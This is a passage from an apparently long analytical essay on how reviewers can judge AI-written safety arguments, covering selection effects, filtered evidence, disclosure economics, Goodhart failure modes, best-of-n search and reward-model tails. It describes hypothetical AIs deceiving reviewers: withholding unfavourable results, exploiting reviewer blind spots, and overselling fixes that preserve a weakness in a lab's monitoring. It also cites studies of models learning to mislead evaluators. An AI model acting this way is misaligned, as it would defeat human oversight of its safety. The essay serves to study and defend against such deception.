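exp(−v²/(2σ_V²) − (u − v)²/(2σ_D²)).

The first term makes extreme true values unlikely, and the second does the same for extreme errors. Because the exponent is quadratic in v, the true value given the score is again normally distributed, and its mean lies where the exponent is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives v/σ_V² = (u − v)/σ_D², and therefore

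average V at score u = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_D²).

If the true value and the error both have a variance of 1, a fix that scores 3 has an average true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. If the variance of the error is 10 instead, a fix that scores 11 has an average true value of only 1, which is still better than the average for a fix picked at random. These results assume a normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than that, the highest-scoring fixes may be no better than average.

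When the judge's error variance is the same for every fix, the discount changes the value the judge should expect but not which fix to choose. When the variance differs between fixes, the discount can also change the choice. A fix that scores 4 on a subject where the variance is 1 is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the one that scored 11 on a subject where the variance was 10. A judge who took the highest score would tend to choose fixes on the subjects they understand least.

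The fixes differ in how well they work, so choosing one with a high score partly selects for a fix that works better. The twenty drafts, however, were all arguments that the same model was safe, so choosing between them could not make the model safer.

### True statements from an interested party

An arguer can also mislead a judge who can confirm every statement. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false but allows omissions. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is in fact more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the arguer has enough such signs to choose from, a buyer who takes each one at face value will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

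Yudkowsky's simpler case is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What a listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose those flips:

- If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips, the coin favors heads with probability 89 percent.
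- If the speaker picks three heads to report whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59 percent.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 percent.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another that has no prize behind it. If the host always opens an empty door, the contestant should switch to the remaining one. But if the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, switching always loses.

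In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky said that the buyer's estimate should start at 50 percent and rise with each point the arguer makes, because the buyer learns that the arguer had at least that many. It should drop sharply when the arguer says "therefore", because the buyer learns that there are no more. One commenter added that a weak opening should lower the estimate immediately, since people usually begin with their best points, and Yudkowsky agreed. The commenter also said that if lightning killed the arguer after the first sentence, the buyer could infer almost nothing from the lack of further points.

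The reviewers asked for ten pages, so they can't infer much from the AI stopping there. An AI that can always think of another plausible point could keep going even if the model were dangerous. Another commenter noted that an arguer secretly working for the other side could make a weak case on purpose, so a weak case counts against the position being argued only if the buyer knows what the arguer wants.

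Yudkowsky also warned against using this reasoning as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. The blue stamp is still evidence. People who already know a dispute well have usually heard the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to suspect an opponent of hiding more of them. Listeners need to be most careful when they are new to a question and have heard only one side, and the reviewers are more or less in that position.

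### When silence is informative

Economists have worked out when a listener can learn from what an interested party leaves out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has lower lifetime costs, counting the purchase and the fuel. Suppose the chart leaves out repairs, and buyers know that every salesman has repair records and could show them for free. If buyers assumed average repair costs, the salesman with the most reliable furnaces would gain by showing his records. Buyers would then expect worse than average from the salesmen who stayed silent, so the salesman with the next most reliable furnaces would show his too. This continues until only the salesman with the least reliable furnaces has nothing to gain by showing his records. Economists call this unraveling, and it lets a buyer infer from a salesman's silence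 that his furnaces are unreliable.

Unraveling requires that the seller can prove what is true, that disclosure costs nothing, and that everyone knows the seller is informed. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews what happens otherwise. If disclosure is costly, sellers whose news isn't good enough to justify the cost stay silent. If the seller might not know the truth, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding something or doesn't know. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds a common reason that unraveling fails in several earlier models. Others don't know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't prove that there is no more.

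Another problem is that safety reviews usually end in a yes or a no. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies listeners who can take only a limited number of actions. Suppose the evidence would put a model's chance of being safe at 99, 95 or 85 percent, each equally likely, and the reviewers approve anything above 90. If the AI withholds the figure in all three cases, the reviewers' estimate is the average, 93 percent, and they approve. An AI that could prove 99 percent gains nothing by doing so, so the reviewers cannot infer from silence that the figure is 85.

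Selective disclosure can also help the listener. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms and political campaigners who learn what people care about and then choose what to tell them, and show that both sides can benefit. Ten pages listing every result of several hundred experiments would be no easier to judge than ten pages presenting a selection.

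Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may not need competing parties to bring out all the relevant facts if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and what the interested party wants. If the decision-maker lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough, though it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

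The reviewers of the ten pages don't know which facts about the model's internal computations would matter, and they aren't sure of the AI's goals. They are in a better position with the experiments if the laboratory decides in advance which tests the AI must run and keeps its own log of every run. They will then notice a missing result and can assume that it was unfavorable.

### Readers who drop out

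Selection can also act on the audience. The economist Philip Trammell has described this happening with unusual claims that take several rounds of argument to defend. Suppose the case has five steps, and at each step 30 percent of the remaining listeners leave unconvinced. After five steps 17 percent remain (0.7⁵ = 0.168), and all of them believe the claim. A survey of only the people who heard the whole case would find complete agreement, although 83 percent of those who started listening left unconvinced.

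When someone rejects a step and leaves, the believers can also truthfully reply that 70 percent of the people who heard that step accepted it. A bad early step makes faults in the later steps harder to catch, because the people most likely to find them have already left.

Trammell treats each listener's impression as the argument's true strength plus a random error, as in U = V + D. People whose errors favor the claim are more likely to stay to the end. This would happen whether or not the claim was true, so their agreement is weak evidence. Their agreement is better evidence when others leave because the material is too hard, since those who finish a difficult proof may be best able to judge it. It can be hard for an outsider to tell why people left.

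A laboratory could unintentionally select its review panel this way by inviting people who found its earlier safety arguments sound. It would learn more by choosing reviewers at random from everyone qualified, asking them all to read to the end, and counting how many would otherwise have stopped early.

### Refusing to update

A judge might decide to ignore convincing arguments altogether. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a limited form of this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory and found Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well proven but contradicted one another. He decided to trust the professors of archaeology instead. When he now encounters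 a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes complete sense but doesn't change his mind at all.

Alexander's justification is that false arguments on such subjects sound as convincing as true ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Other judges can test themselves the way he did. Suppose a reader tries six theories, no two of which can both be true, and finds five of them convincing. At least five of the six are false, and at least four of those convinced the reader, so the reader's false-acceptance rate is at least 80 percent. The reviewers could ask their AI for ten equally polished pages arguing that the new model is dangerous. If those pages also convince them, they should give little weight to either argument.

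A law student who read the essay supported it with *Buck v. Bell*, the case in which the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilization of people the state considered unfit. Nearly everyone involved had good-sounding legal and scientific arguments for it. The only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons, and the student thought he was wrong about everything else. The student admitted that Butler may just have been lucky.

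The policy misses some true arguments. Of the 1,000 claims in the first example, 200 were true. If each right acceptance gains 1 and each wrong one loses 9, a judge with a false-acceptance rate of 0.1 who acts on every convincing draft gains 120 and loses 720, and would do far better to refuse them all. A judge with a rate of 0.001 gains 120 and loses about 7, so refusing them all would give up a net gain of about 113. If each wrong acceptance loses only 1, even the first judge gains 120 and loses 80, for a net gain of 40.

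This comparison is about refusing to act on the argument; refusing to update on it goes further and is harder to defend. A reviewer whose confidence has risen from 20 to 60 percent should still not deploy the model, but has a much better reason to run another experiment. Ignoring the argument completely makes sense only when its likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that updating would not change any decision, including what to investigate next.

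Alexander would mostly accept such limits. He usually trusts his own reasoning, except on subjects he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks most people should be more guarded, and praises doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until reviews of many studies have confirmed them. But he grants that only people who never learn to distrust convincing arguments can discover that something basic is wrong. If every reviewer had learned this distrust, nobody could use an argument to alert a laboratory to a danger that sounded weird.

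Such a defense may also be harder to keep up against an AI than against a stranger with a theory. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, warns that people who treat these systems as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners may come to trust and defer to them.

### When convincing arguments are everywhere

Alexander's problem was confined to a few subjects. Ari Deller, a doctoral student in philosophy at Cambridge, argues in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) that it could spread to most of what people believe because of arguments. Deller expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, but thinks it may well not become reliably truthful. Developers can train for persuasiveness because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them, but people increasingly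 lack the knowledge to judge whether an argument is true, so developers often cannot train for truth.

Such systems would produce convincing arguments for any conclusion, so a large share of the convincing arguments in circulation would be bad. Deller concludes that this gives people an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop counting something as support for a belief, but not a reason to think the belief is false. For example, someone who learns that a thermometer is broken loses their reason to trust its reading, but has not learned that the temperature is different. A person who believed an AI's argument under these conditions would not have knowledge, even if the conclusion happened to be true.

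Deller's claim is stronger than the familiar point that any argument might be wrong. He draws an analogy with jewelers, who used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat. Moissanite, another gemstone, passes the same test, but that mattered little until manufacturers began mass-producing it in the 1990s. After that, passing the test no longer showed that a stone was a diamond.

People might protect themselves by becoming more vigilant, but Deller thinks this leads to a dilemma. If AI arguments still persuade them, the problem remains. If they are vigilant enough to reject the bad arguments, they will also reject good ones, and will again be unable to learn from arguments. Alexander's policy would have this same drawback if a whole society adopted it.

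McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, accepts the conclusion but thinks the danger comes from quantity. AI can argue every side of a question with almost no effort, so people will face far more arguments than they can examine, many for conclusions that cannot all be true. This is a danger even if the arguments are only about as persuasive as good human ones. McKenna points out that the jewelers' test failed because there was so much moissanite, not because moissanite passed the test especially well. If every stone passes, a stone that passes has a 99 percent chance of being a diamond when one stone in a hundred is moissanite, but only a 50 percent chance when half are.

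In terms of Bayes' rule, Deller worries mainly about a rising false-acceptance rate, which lowers the likelihood ratio. McKenna worries that a smaller share of the arguments people see will be for true conclusions, which lowers the prior odds. Both can happen at once, and either can bring a judge's confidence below the threshold for acting.

One of McKenna's objections, that Deller's argument depends on a forecast about future AI, has become weaker. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This is not yet the enormous advantage that Deller predicts, but it is a large step toward it.

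McKenna's other objection is harder to answer. Intellectuals also produce persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad, yet few people would say we can learn nothing from them. McKenna thinks Deller's best reply is that human arguments are slow and difficult to produce, which would make the difference between human and AI arguments one of quantity after all. Wojtowicz, in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, notes that theorists still can't fully explain why persuasion takes people so much work, which makes it hard to predict what will happen when AI can do it with almost no effort.

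The two also disagree about remedies. Deller proposes regulation of persuasive AI and technical work on systems that aim at truth. McKenna doubts that rules for individual products can do much when so many producers are flooding the market. A single laboratory is in a better position, because it decides how many drafts its AI writes and can keep them all.

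## When harder search makes the best-looking argument less reliable

In the calculations so far, selection at worst wasted the reviewers' time. The best of a thousand drafts left their belief near 20 percent, where it had started, and the highest-scoring fix was still better than average. Yudkowsky has made the stronger argument that, beyond some point, searching harder for what a judge finds convincing makes the winning argument less likely to be sound.

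### A machine that writes highly rated sentences

In a discussion under Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Yudkowsky made the argument using an imaginary machine that outputs English sentences. A human operator rates each sentence from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seems, and the machine searches for the one that will get the highest rating. The operator can type hints about what would help, and the machine can learn from a webcam or an archive of the internet. The machine sounds useful, and its design resembles the way developers already train language models.

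Yudkowsky sets aside the more familiar worries. He supposes that the machine wants only high ratings, that it doesn't plan beyond the current sentence, and that it can't seize control of the rating button. He thinks it would still go wrong, for the following reasons:

1. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved among other people, some of whom were trying to mislead them.
2. That ability is therefore roughly in balance with the persuasive effort that humans can make, and nothing prepared it for much more.
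3. A machine whose sentences get higher ratings than any human's is searching harder against the ratings than a human does.
4. If it searches hard enough, it will find sentences that get top ratings because they exploit faults in the operator's judgment, including faults nobody knows about.

The first step led to a side dispute over a theory by Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier that Ngo's post had drawn on. Ngo summarized it as saying that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments, which Yudkowsky called obviously false. He argued that if a mutation made one person responsive to a new and better type of argument, that person would gain nothing in debates, because nobody else would find such arguments convincing, and would become worse at guessing what persuades others. So responding to good arguments must have had some other benefit. Otherwise, Yudkowsky said, there would be no reason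 for the arguments that sway humans to be any use in building a spaceship. Ngo replied that he had meant a contest in which arguers try to convince and listeners try to pick out the more correct arguments. On both accounts, human judgment is connected to the truth, but only human persuaders have tested that connection.

The third step is less certain than it looks. A doctor may get better ratings than a quack by knowing more medicine, without looking for weaknesses in the patients' judgment. A machine that knows more than its operator could also earn some of its high ratings by being right. But an operator who can't check what the machine says can't tell from the ratings whether it was right or had found weaknesses in the operator's judgment.

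### Searching what exists and what could exist

Yudkowsky compares the operator to an early web search engine. Someone who wanted an omelet recipe could search for "omelet", and pages that used the word more often were more likely to be about omelets. A few pages only quoted the saying about breaking eggs, but the method worked well enough.

Among all the pages that someone could write, however, those that use the word most often just repeat "omelet omelet omelet". No such pages existed at first, but once many people relied on keyword search, sellers of Viagra had a reason to create them. Frequent use of the word had been a good sign of a recipe among the pages that people happened to have written, but it stopped being one when sellers began to search through the pages they could write.

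Computer security has the same pattern. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the excess overwrites the address of the instruction the computer will run next. Random inputs might not produce a successful attack before the end of the universe, but an attacker can work one out in an afternoon. Tests with random or typical inputs are therefore weak evidence that a system is secure. The Rowhammer attack repeatedly writes to one part of memory until a bit flips in a protected part nearby. An engineer who didn't know about this effect could read the attack code and see no reason for it to work.

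The reviewers' experience with human colleagues is like a test with typical inputs. It can show that the reviewers rarely accept false arguments of the usual kind, but not how many unusual false arguments they would accept.

Suppose one candidate argument in 10,000 is false but outscores every sound one. The table shows what happens when a laboratory picks the top scorer from a growing number of candidates. As in the earlier model, the sound candidates' true value and error are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1. A false argument has a value of 0, the average for the sound ones.

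| Candidates | Chance that a false argument wins | Average true value if a sound one wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 3.10 | 0.00 |

Regressional Goodhart alone would give the third column, where a larger search still finds a better winner. In the last column, the winner improves until the search reaches about a thousand candidates, and then larger searches reverse the gains. The decline would be greater if accepting a false argument did more harm than accepting an average one.

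Choosing the best of n drafts can only return a draft that the model would sometimes have written anyway. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that this method's ability to find a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces the exploit and how many drafts are drawn. Training on ratings is less limited in this way because it makes highly rated outputs more likely in every later draft.

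The failure in the table is extremal Goodhart, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can arise. A judge's rule may be too simple, like a straight line that fits a short stretch of a curve and misses the rest. Or the rule may be correct where the judge learned it but stop applying beyond some boundary. For example, reviewers may have learned that an argument that answers all their objections is usually sound. This rule is reasonable for human authors, because few people can anticipate every objection without understanding the subject. But an AI that can predict what each reviewer will ask may be able to answer every objection and still be wrong.

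### How large the judge's errors can get

Whether strong selection helps or hurts depends a lot on how often the judge makes very large errors. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and the richest people have many thousands of times the average, whereas height is light-tailed, so nobody is ten times as tall as average.

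*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about the score U = V + D, where V is true value and D is the judge's error. Both require V and D to be independent, and both describe how the average V of the candidates the laboratory keeps changes as it raises the minimum score.

- If the error has light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average V of the candidates that remain grows without limit.
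- If the error has heavy tails, and these are sufficiently heavier than the tails of V, the average V of those candidates returns to the average for all candidates. The selection has achieved nothing.

The reason is that a high score can come from a high true value, a large error, or a mix of the two, and selection mostly finds the most likely combination. If the true value V and the error D are both normal with a variance of 1, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5. This even split is about 70 billion times as likely as an average candidate with an error of 10, because the density falls by a larger factor with each further step into a normal tail. Suppose instead that true values are still normal but large errors follow a power law, with a density proportional to 1/D⁴. An average candidate with an error of 10 is then about 17,000 times as likely as the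 even split, and almost everything with a very high score is an ordinary candidate whose value the judge has badly overestimated.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective one can afford to be. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all candidates, they suggest that with thick-tailed errors it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than

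√(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping roughly the top half. With 0.99 it means the top 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, picking the best of a thousand drafts would require a correlation of about 0.9999995, far higher than any human reviewer achieves.

If the errors are normally distributed, the paper's approximation lets the laboratory select down to about one candidate in 50 billion, at a correlation of 0.99, before the score loses most of its value as a guide. Two judges could therefore have the same excellent record on ordinary arguments, yet one could be safe to use with an enormous search while the other failed when selecting the top 10 percent. The second judge makes rare, large errors, which a record of ordinary cases is unlikely to contain.

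### Staying close to the old model

Developers who use RLHF usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every output the same probability and rises as the probabilities differ more. They hope that a model that behaves much as before will keep producing outputs whose scores are accurate.

Kwa and colleagues show that this fails if scores are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach any average score while staying as close as one likes to the original. It behaves normally almost always, but very occasionally gives an output with an enormous score. Suppose the original model gives an output scoring above x with probability 1/x³. A new model could give an output scoring a million once in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by 10, but its KL divergence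 from the original would be only about 0.0003. Picking the better of two drafts can produce a divergence of up to 0.19.

If the judge's errors cause those enormous scores, the new model is no better than the old one. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is only a return to the original model's average. They don't claim that training would find such a model, which is one of many that score well. They think training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, the penalty works, and relaxing it lets true value grow without limit.

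They then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. Its scores for random strings were less clear, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only small gains, on texts that the chat model would almost never write. These results are encouraging but limited, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of the length they used, and a fault that one text in a million triggers would probably not appear among 16,000.

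A scale with a maximum score prevents catastrophic Goodhart in this strict sense, because no score can be enormous. Yudkowsky's operator, who can't give more than 100, is therefore protected from it. But the failure in the table still happens if some false arguments get 100 when the best sound ones get 99.

### Errors that are worse for worse arguments

The theorem that light tails are safe assumes that the judge's error is independent of the true value, but in practice the two are often related. In OpenAI's work on reward models, strong optimization reduced true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because error and quality were not independent.

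A case based on one of theirs shows that this can happen without heavy tails or any overall bias. A judge sees exactly how good a fix is if it is more than one standard deviation above or below average. For all other fixes, the judge's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores go almost entirely to these middling fixes, because they are the only ones the judge can overrate. However hard the laboratory selects, the average true value of the winners won't end up above 1. If the errors were independent of quality, that average would keep rising.

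Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a more damaging case, in which the judge's error tends to be larger for worse candidates. Harder selection then drives the winners' true value down toward its minimum. They found that the fall is faster when the tail of the error is somewhat lighter, because very large errors are then rarer and so are stronger evidence that the candidate was terrible. If the tail follows a power law with exponent 3, doubling the score threshold cuts the winners' average true value to a quarter, and with exponent 5 it cuts it to a sixteenth. When value and error were both normally distributed, the dependence between them did not have this effect, and harder selection kept improving the winner as long as true value varied more than the error did.

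El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case. The judge's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but very large errors are most common among the worst candidates. As selection gets stronger, the winner's expected quality falls without limit.

Written arguments could well resemble these cases, because an author with a bad argument has more reason to work on its presentation than one who can simply state a sound argument. The judge's largest errors would then come from the worst arguments.

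### When the arguer looks for the fault

So far the false arguments have turned up by accident. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent looks for them because it wants the judge to accept a false conclusion. If one argument in 10,000 beats every sound one, a random search needs thousands of drafts to have a good chance of finding it, but an arguer who understands the reviewers' blind spot needs only one. The reviewers would then log a single draft and apply almost no discount for the number of drafts, even though the arguer had searched through many possibilities before writing.

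An agent can also exploit a selection that the judge makes. In a model by Manheim and Garrabrant, the agent acts first, and then a regulator picks whatever scores highest on a known measure. Suppose the reviewers ask an AI for twenty fixes, and the AI wants to preserve a weakness in the laboratory's monitoring. It could oversell the fixes that preserve the weakness and undersell those that remove it. Even if preserving the weakness has no connection with a fix's true quality across all twenty, reviewers who choose the most impressive write-up will probably choose a fix that keeps the weakness. Reading all twenty drafts, which was the remedy when the AI showed only its best one, would not help them.

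A light-tailed record of the judge's errors is less reassuring when the AI may have aims of its own. The tail describes how often large errors come up in some collection of arguments, but an adversary doesn't draw from that collection. Its success depends only on whether an argument that would fool the judge exists and whether it can find that argument.

### Raising what people can judge

Ngo agreed with Yudkowsky's argument and took it as a reason to want debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge. He hoped debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expected it to fail eventually as well, but perhaps only after people had used it to find a better way to align AI systems. He said he had no strong intuitions about whether this hope was justified.

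In the table's example, a better procedure would make the dangerous arguments rarer. If it reduced them from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the laboratory could search 100,000 candidates, rather than 1,000, before the chance of a false winner reached 10 percent. That might be enough, but it depends on how hard the AI has to search to solve the problem the laboratory cares about, which nobody knows.

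In the discussion under Ngo's post, William_S suggested giving the machine less to exploit. For example, the machine could be allowed to output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and the operator would judge each step without seeing the earlier ones. William_S wouldn't expect this kind of reward hacking there, because a harder theorem can take more steps without any single step being harder to judge. The operator would also never read a long, persuasive story. William_S thought debate could do the same for other questions if researchers learned how to split arguments into separate steps, but wasn't sure this was possible.

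The ten-page safety argument illustrates two difficulties. Ten papers that share one doubtful assumption can each look fine to a reviewer who reads only one of them. An argument also needs only one bad step to reach a false conclusion, so an arguer who knows one kind of step that can fool the judge can make every other step correct and rely on that one.

### Limiting the search

Another option is to search less. The commenter Ofer considered the argument that nobody needs a machine strong enough to overwhelm its operator's judgment, because a developer could train one that performs at roughly human level and run many copies of it. Judging a human-level arguer should be about as hard as judging a human colleague, which reviewers have some practice doing.

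Ofer answered with a passage by Yudkowsky about imitation. Training a machine to perform like a human and behave well may be much harder than training one to get the highest rating it can, because the target is narrower. For example, Yudkowsky says it is easier to build a program that would beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Similarly, a machine that could pass for a human under close questioning would need every human ability the questions could reveal, in addition to its own, and would probably be smarter than any human.

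This shows that exact imitation is hard, but the reply doesn't require it. Reviewers need an AI that argues no more persuasively than their colleagues and doesn't want to deceive them, and the imitation can be inaccurate in many other ways. Imitation also has more support than the exchange suggests. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that training an advanced system to imitate humans could lead to human extinction, two of them by Yudkowsky, and explain why they think each is wrong. However, their paper is about extinction, not the quality of arguments. A faithful imitation of a human expert would also reproduce the expert's mistakes.

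Many copies can also add up to a strong search. If a thousand human-level copies write a hundred drafts each and the laboratory keeps the most convincing one, it has searched 100,000 candidates. No single draft exceeds what a human could write, but in the table's example the chosen draft is almost certainly false. To benefit from human-level arguers, the laboratory must also avoid choosing among their drafts by how convincing they are.

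Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this approach some mathematical support. They study an AI that pursues a fixed, slightly wrong goal defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and the danger comes from competence. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with a badly specified goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Similarly, an unconvincing writer is harmless to reviewers because they reject what it writes. Specifying a safe goal would require the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information, but limiting the AI's abilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. This raises the question of how much to limit them.

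### Where the breaking point lies

Yudkowsky is nearly certain that human judgment will fail if an AI searches hard enough for a convincing argument. But his reasoning doesn't establish how much search that takes, and it would be just as valid if judgment failed at a hundred drafts or at a trillion. A reviewer needs to know whether this AI searched that hard when asked for these ten pages.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't tell in advance whether further optimization will help, do nothing or cause harm. In the mathematical results, the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the proxy and the goal. Measuring that tail would require comparing the two, but human goals are too vague and context-dependent to write down as a function. Maier and colleagues consider harm a plausible default for general-purpose AI,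 because the gap can grow in every respect that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They conclude that optimization needs a principled limit. Developers could stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

It is hard to see how anyone could choose such a margin without knowing the breaking point. A limit might be too loose to prevent the failure, or so tight that the AI is useless. The claim that harm is the default is also weaker than the claim about where the breaking point lies, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions. Applying them to AI systems in general requires judging which family those systems resemble.

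The claim about location is well supported, however, because small differences in the judge can move the breaking point enormously. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies a system that writes n answers and submits the one with the highest score. Suppose that scores are normal, and that correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Accuracy then rises with n at first and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

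n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 80 trillion answers. At 1.5 it comes at about 3,000, and at 2 it comes at 7. A laboratory that had only a rough estimate of this one number would know almost nothing about how far it could safely search.

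Testing a judge on small searches can miss the problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares a judge who makes only normal errors with one who also makes a more dangerous kind of error at some low rate. With enough candidates, the first judge picks nearly the best one possible, while the second does no better than chance. With few candidates, their results are nearly the same because a dangerous error probably hasn't come up yet. If true values run from 0 to 1 and the dangerous errors affect one candidate in 10,000, the two judges' average results differ by at most 0.01 for any search of up to 100 candidates. Rarer errors can stay hidden in larger searches. If they affect one candidate in 20,000, the same limit holds for up to 200 candidates.

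*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an equation for the number of drafts beyond which picking the highest-scoring one starts to reduce true quality. Solving it requires knowing the true quality of the outputs at each score. A laboratory could do this for coding problems with known answers and find, for example, that true quality starts to fall when its reviewers choose from more than 200 drafts. To apply that limit to safety arguments, the laboratory would have to assume, without being able to check, that its reviewers' rare, large errors are no more common with those arguments.

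Reasoning from extreme cases also can't show that a proxy fails under the amount of optimization people actually apply. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the Goodhart mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimization always makes things worse. They do imply that a proxy needs testing under the selection pressure it will face. A judge who has been right about a hundred arguments found by mild searches has not been tested on arguments found by strong ones.

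### Signs that an argument is outside the judge's experience

Reviewers can't measure how close they are to the point where harder search starts to make the best-looking argument less reliable, but they can often tell that an argument differs from those in their track record. The simplest sign is its score, which is how often it convinces them. Suppose no argument that later proved correct convinced them more than 85 times out of 100, and a new one would convince them 99 times. Their track record can't show whether the higher score makes the new argument more likely to be correct, because it contains no comparable cases.

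Reviewers can learn more from how an argument was produced than from its text. The laboratory may have let the AI write a thousand drafts when earlier tests allowed ten, or trained it on the same reviewers' approval since they last checked its work. In either case, the reviewers' track record comes from a weaker search than the one that produced this argument, even if its ten pages look familiar.

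A laboratory can also test how much of an argument's force comes from the writing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how strong optimization leads to outputs of a kind that was rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The laboratory could ask someone who doesn't know the conclusion to restate each step in plain language, then show that version to new reviewers. If the argument loses most of its force, much of that force came from the writing. A clumsy restatement can also weaken a good argument, so the laboratory should put some arguments of known quality through the same process for comparison.

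Another warning sign is a crucial step of a kind the reviewers have never seen tested. An engineer would have marked nothing in the Rowhammer code as dangerous, because the danger came from a fact about memory chips that the engineer didn't know. If the ten pages depend on a new way of reading a model's internal computations, the reviewers' success with arguments about ordinary experiments is weak evidence that they would notice a mistake in it.

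These signs show that the reviewers' old false-acceptance rate no longer applies, so a calculation that uses it will overstate how likely the conclusion is to be true. They don't show that the conclusion is false, because a real discovery may also be unusually convincing and depend on something new. Reviewers also can't safely rely on the absence of these signs, because an AI that wanted to deceive them and knew what they were looking for could write ten plain, moderately convincing pages with no unfamiliar steps.

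## What experiments show about persuasion and accuracy

The acceptance rates in the calculations so far were invented. To measure real ones, experimenters need questions they can answer but the judge can't. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used such questions to test whether training on human approval makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

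### Training a model on approval

The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. Evaluators who knew the programming language well had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test inputs.

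Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from a public website where users compare different chatbots' answers. For the coding task, the model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests. People then judged each model's work from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

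| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
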